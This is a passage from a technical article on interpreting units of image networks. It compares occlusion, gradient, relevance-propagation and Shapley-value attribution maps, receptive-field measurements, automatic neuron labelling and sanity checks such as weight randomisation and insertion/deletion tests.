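| Activation map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop when covered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The activation map marks only pixel 5, which is blank, while occlusion marks pixels 3 and 7, where the spots are. In a photograph of a face, such a channel would be most active over the bridge of the nose, and a viewer shown a tight crop of that area might call the channel a nose detector.

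In deeper layers, the highlighted spot can also be much smaller than the neuron's receptive field. Neighbouring neurons in AlexNet's conv5 are 16 pixels apart, so linear interpolation turns a single active neuron into a spot about 32 pixels wide, whatever the size of the pattern, while the neuron's theoretical receptive field is 163 pixels wide. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) argues that ordinary interpolation ignores the receptive field behind each value, and spreads each value over a bell-shaped area instead. In the example above, this would widen the spot enough to include both bright pixels, but the spot would still peak at the blank one.

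The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the assumption that a late feature map lines up with the image "a huge leap of trust", though it adds that convolutional networks do keep information roughly in place. In transformers, where one position can draw on any other, the misalignment can be larger. A crop as wide as the measured receptive field relies less on this assumption, because it will usually contain the pattern even if the pattern is off-centre, but it also includes more background.

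Achtibat and colleagues trace the channel's activation back through the layers to the pixels using relevance propagation, rather than enlarging its feature map. They use the resulting relevance map to mask distracting background in the images that activate the channel most. The method also works for fully connected layers, which have no feature map.

### What people saw in the segmented images

Zhou and colleagues gave their segmented images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each unit, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most and answered three questions:

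1. What theme do the images share? Workers could answer in their own words, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines".
2. Which images do not fit the theme?
3. Is the theme a simple element or colour, a material or texture, a region or surface, an object part, an object, or a scene?

To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores. Workers could submit their answers only after marking these as not fitting.

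Zhou and colleagues define a unit's precision as the percentage of images that fit its label. Georgia Tech's lecture slides on the study, *What's going on inside deep networks?*, give examples from pool5 of Places-CNN, which recognises scenes.

| Unit | Label | Group | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | legs | object part | 96% |
| 76 | ocean | scene | 93% |
| 13 | lamps | object | 84% |
| 112 | pool table | object | 70% |
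| 22 | dinner table | scene | 60% |

The researchers compared the types of theme using only the units with a precision above 75% (at least 46 of the 60 images), which made up about 60% of each layer.

Among the units that passed, those in pool1 and pool2 more often had labels for simple elements and colours, and those in conv4 and pool5 for objects and scenes. The training task also affected the labels. Places-CNN had more units for objects and scenes, while ImageNet-CNN, which was trained to recognise objects, had more units for object parts. The object units in Places-CNN are somewhat surprising, since its training images had no object labels.

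The number of object detectors in pool5 of Places-CNN is uncertain. The slides give 151 of 256 units, but the paper's text says that 115 units do not detect objects, which leaves 141. Either count is more than half of the layer (59% or 55%), so Places-CNN still has more object detectors than ImageNet-CNN, for which the slides give 59 of 256 (23%).

Several units often shared a label. In Places-CNN, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each responding most to a different type of lamp. In ImageNet-CNN, 15 units detected dogs. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units per object in Places-CNN correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a database of scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a scene. The network had apparently learned to detect the objects that helped it identify scenes.

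### Matching units to labelled pixels

Crowd workers take time and money, and different workers may choose different words. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with a dataset of images whose contents people had already labelled. The dataset, Broden, combines several collections and covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

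For each channel, the method finds the activation that only 0.5% of positions across the dataset exceed. It enlarges the channel's feature map and marks every pixel above this threshold. It then compares the marked pixels with the pixels that carry each label:

IoU = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels marked, labelled or both.

IoU stands for intersection over union. The sums run over the whole dataset, except for images with no labels of the relevant category. The channel gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

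This threshold is low. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000, the two sets need to share only about 77 pixels to reach it. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A label that barely passes is still weak evidence that the channel detects the named concept.

The score also depends on how common the concept is. If trees cover 5% of the pixels and a channel marks 0.5%, all on trees, its IoU is only 0.5/5 = 0.1. The method also enlarges the activation maps, so the pair-of-eyes detector would probably score better for "nose" than for "eye".

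Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asking whether the label described most of the highlighted regions. They used only units that people had already labeled consistently.

| Layer | Network Dissection labels accepted | Human labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 54% | 83% |
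| conv4 | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 | 71% | 91% |

The automatic labels did worst in conv1, where Broden has few words for the simple patterns that units detect. They came closer to human labels in conv5, but still trailed by 20 percentage points.

The same method gave evidence that individual channels are worth naming. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5, replacing each channel with a weighted mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, so a network could classify images equally well from the mixtures, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

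### Labels from language models

Recent systems use a language model to do what the crowd workers did. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, collects the patches that most strongly activate each feature of a sparse autoencoder and uses an external model to summarise what they share. It uses the labels only to group similar features, so a slightly wrong word does little harm, though it would matter more if the label were the result.

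Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also test the label proposed for a feature. They divide each image into a grid and have a captioning model describe every patch. A language model proposes a label based on the captions and activations for five top images. A language model then uses this label and the captions from ten other images, five top and five random, to predict the activation of each patch. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

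This tests whether the label contains enough information to predict activations, which is a stricter test than whether it sounds right. But the label can only be as good as the captions. If a feature responds to a diagonal edge and the captions mention only "part of a wing", the language model can't identify the edge. Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with several existing measures of how interpretable such features are, and found that the measures didn't correlate with the score or with one another. A feature that looks interpretable on one measure may therefore not look interpretable on another.

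*LINE* labels a unit without crops or captions. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that strongly activate the unit and five random ones. A language model uses their scores to propose a new concept, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The unit's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best three concepts, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label.

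For one unit in ResNet-50, the initial list included "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66. After finding "weightlifting", the search continued with bars and weights and never returned to pool tables. This is a weakness, because a unit that responds to both may detect two different patterns. On average, the language model supplied the winning label for about a quarter of units, and the initial list of class names would have missed these labels.

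### Testing a label by making new images

If a label is correct, new pictures of the named thing should activate the unit. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage naming system around this test and applied it to units in the layer just before the classifier.

The researchers first discarded units without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation was more than ten times their median. For each remaining unit, they cropped the top 20 images around the peak of the activation map and clustered the crops, so that a unit with several preferences could receive several labels. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, then selected the two best concepts for each cluster from a fixed list. Finally, an image generator made pictures of each concept, and the researchers measured the share that activated the unit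 more than 99% of ordinary test photographs do. This activation rate would be 1% for random photographs.

One unit in ResNet-18 received the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", both of which seemed plausible from its top images. The activation rate was 0.26 for beards and 0.98 for the coat, so the system rejected the beard label. The top images alone would not have been enough to choose between them, since an animal with a curly coat can also have a beard.

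| Method, on ResNet-50 | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% |
| CLIP-Dissect, which matches top images to a word list | 57.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, without selection, clustering or verification | 45.6% |
| Ji and colleagues, without verification | 72.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, full system | 86.3% |

The headline comparison, 86.3% against 57.9%, overstates the improvement in naming. The full system discards every label whose activation rate is below the initial average, then recalculates the average, which is bound to raise it. The fairer figure is 72.9%, though leaving out units without a clear preference raises this too. Discarding weak labels is sensible for someone who wants a few reliable ones, but it does not help someone who needs to know what the other units do.

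The image generator can also cause a low activation rate. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared photographs with generated counterparts that followed their structure. The photograph activated more neurons in 68.1% of pairs. Ji and colleagues found a larger problem with a network for satellite images, because the generated pictures did not look like real aerial views. Their system's mean activation rate was 75.5% for that network, compared with 84.4% for one that recognises ordinary scenes.

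Removing the named object from a real photograph tests whether the unit's activation depends on that object while keeping most of the scene fixed. *LINE* reports successful cases, but in one set of six edits, removing the object raised the activation once. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or altered something else. It also sometimes changed the image's resolution, which can lower the activation by itself. A person therefore has to inspect the edited images before attributing a drop in activation to the object's removal.

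### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use a small example to show why a wrong label can pass a test. The dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds to pets, so it is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap (IoU) |
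|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Zhou's precision is the first of these measures. Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. The label "animal" gets a perfect score on this measure because workers saw only images that activated the unit, which excluded the bears. Some labels in Zhou's study may therefore be too broad, even if their precision is high.

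Tests on generated images, by contrast, can pass a label that is too narrow. Every picture of a dog activates the pet neuron, so "dog" passes, because the test includes no cats to show that the neuron responds to them too. The activation rate used by Ji and colleagues and the average activation in *LINE* both have this problem. Using both kinds of test helps, because "animal" fails on generated images and "dog" fails on the top images.

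Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by damaging correct labels. They either removed half of the images that fitted a label or doubled the number by adding wrong ones, then checked whether the score fell. The measure behind Zhou's precision never fell when wrong images were added. Only five measures passed reliably, among them IoU and the correlation between label and activation over the whole dataset. Correlation failed when half of the sample consisted of top images, because broad labels again scored too well. With that sample, adding wrong images lowered the score for only about 60% of units. Chiaburu and colleagues sample their test images in much the same way, so their score may also favour broad labels.

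Even an accurate label for the top images can leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. Zhou's workers saw 60 images per unit out of about 200,000, or 0.03%. *LINE* compared the activations of 100 units per network with predictions from their labels across a whole dataset, and the average correlation was only about 0.05. The correlation may be low partly because of the model that made the predictions, but a label such as "weightlifting" also doesn't help predict which of two ordinary street scenes will activate the unit more. To make labels more specific, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the labelling model contrasting examples as well as top images.

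*LINE* suggests that cropping itself may produce labels that are too broad, such as "various perched creatures", because isolated crops are hard to interpret. The paper compares its method with Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of the top images. *LINE* did much better on generated images, but Describe-and-Dissect had the higher correlation on both networks trained to recognise scenes. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence against cropping.

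The available words also limit the labels. Network Dissection cannot name a concept that is missing from Broden, and *LINE* failed to find a feature for graduation clothes because none of its starting words led to that concept. People have a wider vocabulary but prefer to name familiar objects. For one conv4 unit, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection gave the label "crosswalk". Both labels fit a photograph of a pedestrian crossing, so choosing between them requires images with horizontal lines but no crosswalk, such as window blinds or a striped shirt.

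## Comparing occlusion maps with gradients and other attribution methods

Occlusion is one of several ways to score how much each region of an image contributes to a neuron's activation. Most others use the gradient, the rate at which the activation would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed gradient maps for the class scores of image classifiers. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every pixel at once. At each pixel, they kept the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels. They note that the same calculation works for a neuron in any layer.

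### Tiny changes and large ones

Suppose a neuron's activation is min(x, 1), where x is the strength of some pattern in the image. (A network with ReLU can compute this as 1 − max(0, 1 − x).) The activation rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, because a slightly weaker pattern would leave the activation at 1. A gradient map would therefore be blank over the pattern, even though nothing else activates the neuron. Covering the pattern completely sets x to 0 and lowers the activation from 1 to 0.

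The gradient can also be too large. A neuron with the activation max(0, x − 2.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 3, so covering the pattern can lower it by at most 0.1. Its gradient is 1, the same as for a neuron whose activation is x, but covering the pattern would lower that neuron's activation by 3.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the exact relation between the two measurements. If the occluder replaces one input xᵢ with zero, then

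drop = xᵢ × (average gradient as xᵢ moves from 0 to its actual value).

For min(x, 1), the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 over the rest. The average gradient is therefore 1/3, and multiplying it by the path's length gives 3 × 1/3 = 1. For the other neuron, the gradient is 1 only over the last thirtieth of the path, which gives 3 × 1/30 = 0.1.

Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the drop in activation under occlusion a global one, and illustrate the difference with two investments. In their example, an investor's capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, so any extra money should go into the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Similarly, the gradient shows how to adjust a photograph slightly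 to raise a neuron's activation, while occlusion shows which parts of the photograph the activation depended on.

### The effective receptive field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used gradients to measure how much of a neuron's theoretical receptive field noticeably influences it. They define the effective receptive field as the region where the gradient is not negligible. To compute it, they assign a signal of 1 to the chosen neuron and 0 to every other neuron in its layer, then pass this signal back to the pixels.

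In the backward pass, each convolution spreads a gradient value over as many positions as its kernel is wide. If all the weights are equal and the stride is 1, the gradient at a pixel is proportional to the number of paths from that pixel to the neuron. The counts below are for one dimension and kernels three positions wide.

| Layers | Routes from each pixel to the neuron |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
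| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1 |

Dividing a row by its total turns it into probabilities. They are the chances of ending at each pixel after a random walk of n steps, where each step goes left, stays put or goes right with equal probability. The central limit theorem states that the sum of many independent steps approaches a bell curve. The variances of the steps add up, and a step with k equally likely outcomes has a variance of (k² − 1)/12, so

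standard deviation = √(n × (k² − 1)/12).

For 24 layers of 3×3 filters, the theoretical receptive field is 1 + 24 × 2 = 49 pixels wide, and the gradient's spread has a standard deviation of √(24 × 8/12) = 4 pixels. The central 17×17 pixels, which extend two standard deviations each way, cover only 12% of the field's area but contain about 93% of the total gradient. With 96 layers, the theoretical width would be 193 pixels and the standard deviation 8. The effective width grows with the square root of the depth, so it is a smaller fraction of the theoretical width in deeper networks.

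Real kernels have both positive and negative weights, which can cancel. For random weights with an average of zero, Luo and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient spreads in the same way, so its typical size still follows a bell curve. To include ReLU, they also assume that the weights don't affect which neurons are active. In simulated networks with random weights, the effective width grew as the depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Strides made the field larger, and skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, made it smaller.

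Training can enlarge a neuron's effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label the parts of street scenes. During training, the effective field of neurons in the top convolutional layer grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150, still less than a third of the theoretical width of 505 pixels.

Zhou's occlusion measurements show the same trend, with the width falling from 94% of the theoretical width in pool1 to 37% in pool5. To compare the actual sizes, we can extend the formula to AlexNet by multiplying each layer's variance by the square of the product of the strides before it, and treating pooling as averaging. The standard deviation for pool5 is then about 30 pixels, which makes the bell curve 70 pixels wide at half its height. Zhou and colleagues measured 72 pixels in one network and 70 in the other. This agreement is partly luck, because trained weights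 are not uniform and we don't know where Zhou and colleagues drew the edge of a field. For pool1, the formula gives 11 pixels but they measured 18, probably in part because their 11-pixel patch blurs such a small field.

The receptive field sizes measured by occlusion and by gradients can differ, even for the same neuron and image. If a neuron computes min(x, 1) and x is above 1, the gradient is zero, but covering enough of the pattern to bring x below 1 lowers the output. A neuron that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has gradients of 1 and −1 on a plain grey wall, but covering both pixels with the same grey doesn't change its output. A wide patch also enlarges the field measured by occlusion, which doesn't happen with gradients because they don't use a patch.

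The choice of images also affects the result. Luo and colleagues checked their theory with random inputs, while Zhou and colleagues used the photographs that activated each neuron most. An effective receptive field averaged over ordinary images shows where a neuron is usually sensitive, and this area may differ from the one covered by the pattern that activates it strongly.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

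Plain gradient maps look noisy, and researchers have tried to make them clearer by changing the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus made their pictures with one such method, deconvolution, which projects activations back to the pixels. They set every activation in the layer to zero except the chosen one, then worked down through the network. At each max-pooling layer, they put the signal back at the position that had supplied the maximum. They then removed negative values and applied the layer's filters in reverse.

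Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is the same as computing the gradient except at the ReLU. A gradient passes through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores that input and blocks negative backward signals. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules in guided backpropagation.

| ReLU input, forward pass | Signal arriving from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
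|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max pooling, and deconvolution produced no recognisable structure for its higher layers. For channels in the network's sixth and ninth layers, guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures of the patterns in the ten image patches that most activated each channel. Both methods take about as much computation as a gradient, one forward and one backward pass.

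However, a sharp visualization may reflect the photograph rather than the neuron's preference. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this by keeping the image fixed and changing the neuron. They reused the same record of active ReLUs and max-pooling locations, and started the backward pass from the most active neuron, a random neuron, or a random mixture of all the neurons. The visualizations barely changed, especially in the deepest layers. Even the plain gradient highlighted the photograph's foreground object, whichever neuron was selected.

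The pictures also appear to show which part of an image a neuron responds to. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that much of this apparent location comes from the neuron's receptive field, because the signal cannot leave the field and fades towards its edges. A network with random weights produced the same effect.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a small network with random weights to explain mathematically why guided backpropagation produces an image resembling the input photograph. The filters that respond positively to an image patch are, on average, similar to that patch. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with positive weights only, so with enough filters the sum approaches the patch itself, whichever output the experimenter selects. About a thousand 3×3 filters are enough for a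 close match on a colour image. The plain gradient adds the same filters with both positive and negative weights, which cancel and leave noise. Deconvolution also gives noise in this small network, but with max pooling added it behaves much like guided backpropagation.

In a trained VGG16, Nie and colleagues found that the gradient map changed greatly when they selected another class, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change in any of the three. Both studies judged the maps by eye, and a gradient map's individual pixels may change a great deal while the map as a whole stays on the same object.

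These results weaken the grey-square check that Zeiler and Fergus made of their projections for a hidden neuron. Covering the region shown in the projection did lower the neuron's activation. But a method that mostly redraws the image around an active neuron would often pass this check too, because the pattern that activates the neuron lies somewhere in that area.

### Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Shapley values

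Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. The experimenter chooses a baseline b, often a black or grey image, and fades the whole image in from it. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i along the path from b to x).

The formula for integrated gradients resembles the one for occlusion, but integrated gradients changes all the pixels together, in steps along a path from a baseline to the image. The scores add up to the difference between the neuron's activation on the image and on the baseline, a property called completeness. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so the number of passes depends on the number of steps, not the number of pixels. The result depends on the baseline, just as an occlusion map depends on what fills the occluded region.

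Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the neuron's activation among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic version, the ε-rule, is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input if ReLU is the network's only nonlinear function. The ε-rule therefore gives the input of the saturated neuron min(x, 1) a score of 0. DeepLIFT, a related method, instead divides the activation's change from a baseline and gives the correct score of 1.

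*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied a contrastive version of relevance propagation to single neurons in a fully connected layer, where every neuron has the same receptive field. It then removed the patch around the highest point of a neuron's map and ran the network again. In the examples, the neuron's activation fell sharply, sometimes to zero. Occluding the patch tests the map more directly than judging its appearance, because it measures how the neuron responds.

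Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who acted together. Here the players are image regions. The experimenter uncovers the regions one by one, records how much each raises the activation, and averages over every possible order. An exact calculation requires the activation for every combination of regions. A 7×7 grid has 2⁴⁹ combinations, which would take about 18,000 years at a thousand images a second, so practical methods such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample. Shapley values also share occlusion's weakness of needing something to fill the hidden regions.

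The table compares these methods on min(x, 1) at x = 3 and on the two toy neurons from the discussion of redundancy. One neuron fires if either eye is present, and the other fires only if both are. Each neuron has an activation of 10. The two eyes are equally strong, and the pooling layer breaks the tie in favour of the left one.

| Method | min(x, 1) | Either-eye neuron (left, right) | Both-eyes neuron (left, right) | Computation per image |
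|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, or ε-rule | 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 10 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| Covering one region | 1 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | One forward pass per region |
| Shapley values | 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 2ⁿ forward passes for n regions, fewer with sampling |

Integrated gradients attributes the either-eye neuron's activation entirely to the left eye, because max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest input. Shapley values divide the attribution evenly between the eyes but produce the same map for both neurons, so they can't show whether one eye is enough to activate a neuron.

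Ideally, the scores of any set of inputs would add up to the drop in the network's output when those inputs are removed together. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied can achieve this for sets of every size unless the network behaves linearly, because one score per input can't represent interactions between inputs. They then measured how closely the summed scores matched the actual drops for random sets of inputs. Removing one input at a time matched best for very small sets, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better for larger ones.

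Completeness doesn't guarantee useful scores either. According to a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, discussed in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a method that is both complete and linear may do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near a given input. A method is linear if its map for a sum of two outputs is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

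### Grad-CAM on a hidden neuron

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from a layer's feature maps. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025), in *Region-CAM*, set out the formula for a class score. For a neuron with activation a, the weight of channel k in an earlier layer is

αₖ = (1/N) × Σ ∂a/∂Fₖ(i), summed over the channel's N positions i,

and the map is max(0, Σ αₖFₖ), summed over the channels, where Fₖ is the feature map of channel k. The experimenter then enlarges the map to the size of the image. The cost is one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

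Averaging over positions makes sense for a class, because the object could be anywhere, but it causes problems for a single convolutional neuron. A conv5 neuron in AlexNet takes input from a 3×3 window of positions in conv4. Grad-CAM reduces the neuron's weights for that window to one number per channel and multiplies the channel's whole feature map by it, so the result can highlight places outside the neuron's receptive field. Away from the image borders, all active neurons in the same conv5 channel get identically shaped maps, because they share a kernel.

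The related method LayerCAM avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient and the activation at each position. Both methods still enlarge a feature map, so they can highlight the place where an earlier channel is active instead of the pixels that activated it.

### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a neuron has learned, it should change when the experimenter replaces the network's weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights cumulatively from the output layer down, and also one layer at a time, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

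Guided backpropagation failed the test of random weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also lists Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, as a method that does not depend on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes deconvolution as well. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to the weights. For integrated gradients, randomizing just the last layer reduced the correlation between the original and new pixel rankings to almost zero.

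*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, tested Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. The test randomized layers of the network and compared the new maps with the originals for 40 images. When only the classification layer was randomized, the rank correlation between the maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. When every layer was randomized, it was 0.18 and 0.26. Much of the SmoothGrad map therefore reflected simple image structure rather than what the classifier had learned.

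Binder and colleagues criticise the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains their objection that randomising from the top leaves much of the input's structure intact in the lower layers, so two maps can look similar even if the method does depend on the weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the images also affect the test result. In a photograph with one object, a map of what the network uses may look like a map of the object's edges. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained network, and their maps looked different in a random network. Since both methods passed, the modified test gives no reason to prefer the gradient. But it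 does not refute Nie and colleagues, because it compares trained networks with random ones rather than two neurons in the same network.

How similar two maps appear can also depend on the measure used. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a transformer and compared its built-in explanation maps before and after. Their cosine similarity was high, at 0.963, but their patch rankings were negatively correlated, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 11%, about as much as by chance. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if their peaks are in different places.

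The experimenter has to start the test at the hidden neuron's own layer. Randomising conv4 and conv5 cannot change the map of a conv3 neuron, because the neuron doesn't depend on those layers. The neuron may also become inactive once its weights are random, so the experimenter should record its value before ReLU. An occlusion map will usually change, since it records the activation directly, but it may not change completely, because a random filter can still respond to strong edges in the photograph.

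*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method that passes may still be uninformative. A map of random numbers would pass if the experimenter drew new numbers each time.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Insertion and deletion tests check whether the regions with the highest scores affect the activation. In an insertion test, the experimenter starts with a blank or blurred image, adds patches of the original from highest score to lowest, and records the activation after each. In a deletion test, the experimenter starts with the full image and removes the patches in the same order. With a good map, the activation rises quickly in the first test and falls quickly in the second.

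Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on an image with four patches. A dog's ear contributes 6, its eye contributes 4, and the fence and the sky contribute nothing. The table shows an insertion test for two maps that rank the patches differently.

| Patches added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A: ear, eye, fence, sky | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Map B: fence, ear, sky, eye | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

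The usual score is the area under the curve divided by the largest possible area. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.775 for map A and 0.425 for map B. In the deletion test, where lower is better, map A scores 0.225 and map B scores 0.575.

Insertion and deletion tests can give conflicting scores when evidence is redundant. For the either-eye neuron, a map that ranks the left eye first and the right eye last among four patches gets the best possible insertion score, because the left eye alone restores the activation. The same map gets the worst possible deletion score, because the activation stays at 10 until the right eye is removed in the last step.

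The main objection to these tests is that most of their images are patches on a blank background, unlike anything in training. An order of patches could score well because it quickly produces an artificial edge that activates the neuron. The test also favours methods that resemble it. RISE, for example, builds its map by hiding parts of the image, which is also how a deletion test judges the map. *qZACH-ViT* found that RISE performed strongly in such tests even though its maps barely changed after randomisation, with a cosine similarity of almost 1, and therefore treats the scores with caution.

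Arora and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the area under the curve in a benchmark that ranks the internal components of language models. A curve can rise above the original output, and those high values can offset poor performance elsewhere. The area also gives most weight to large sets of components. Even a random order scored about 0.25, because the output recovered between including half the components and including all of them. A similar problem would arise for a neuron that depends on two patches out of 196, since nearly all of the area comes from the later patches. It is better to report the curve itself, or at least the activation after the first few patches, along with the result for a random order.

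### Sparse features in a vision transformer

The difference between where a unit is active and what activates it can be larger in vision transformers, because their attention layers let each patch's position take in information from all the others. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* studied this in CLIP ViT-L/14, the image half of a CLIP model. Its units were features from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of mostly inactive features. For a vector of activations h, the features are

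z = max(0, W(h − b)),

where W and b are learned weights and biases. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the features, which keeps most of them inactive.

Researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. The study instead traced the feature's activation back to the input patches. One feature, labelled "despair", was most active on background floor, but attribution pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when a frowning face appeared with the pills.

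The study inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the regions that attribution identified. These non-local features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. With only 100 features per layer, sampling error alone means the true share in layer 22 could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, and judging whether two regions match is partly subjective. Most features were local, so their most active patches remained a reasonable guide.

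In the study's insertion test, attribution ranked the patches better than the feature's own activation did across the layers, though the advantage was modest for local features. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation adapted to attention, scored best, ahead of integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and the plain gradient. The test started from blank images, so the objection about unnatural inputs also applies.

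The study calls its attribution maps "effective receptive fields", but each map describes one feature on one image, whereas Luo and colleagues used the term for an average over many inputs. In a convolutional network, the theoretical receptive field limits how far the cause of an activation can lie from the active position. In the last layers of a ResNet, that field covers the whole image, so the limit rules out little.

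Even an attribution map that finds the right pixels may not show which property of them matters. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, give examples of two sparse features that are active in nearly the same places, one for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density. They change one feature inside the network and use a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. If z is the feature's activation at a patch and w is its direction in the layer, the altered activations are

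h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z × w.

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and a value above 1 strengthens it. A viewer can compare the two images and see, for instance, a bird's spots become denser.

Gu and colleagues tested whether these altered images help by asking a language model which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. For features of the vision model DINOv3 on photographs of birds, the language model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the top images with their active regions marked, and 68.2% after also seeing the altered images. Adding photographs with low activations to the top images instead raised accuracy to 73.0%, and using all three kinds raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the altered images to the top images lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Photographs with low activations are therefore a simple addition to a sheet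 of top images, and often a more useful one than altered images.

### Choosing a method

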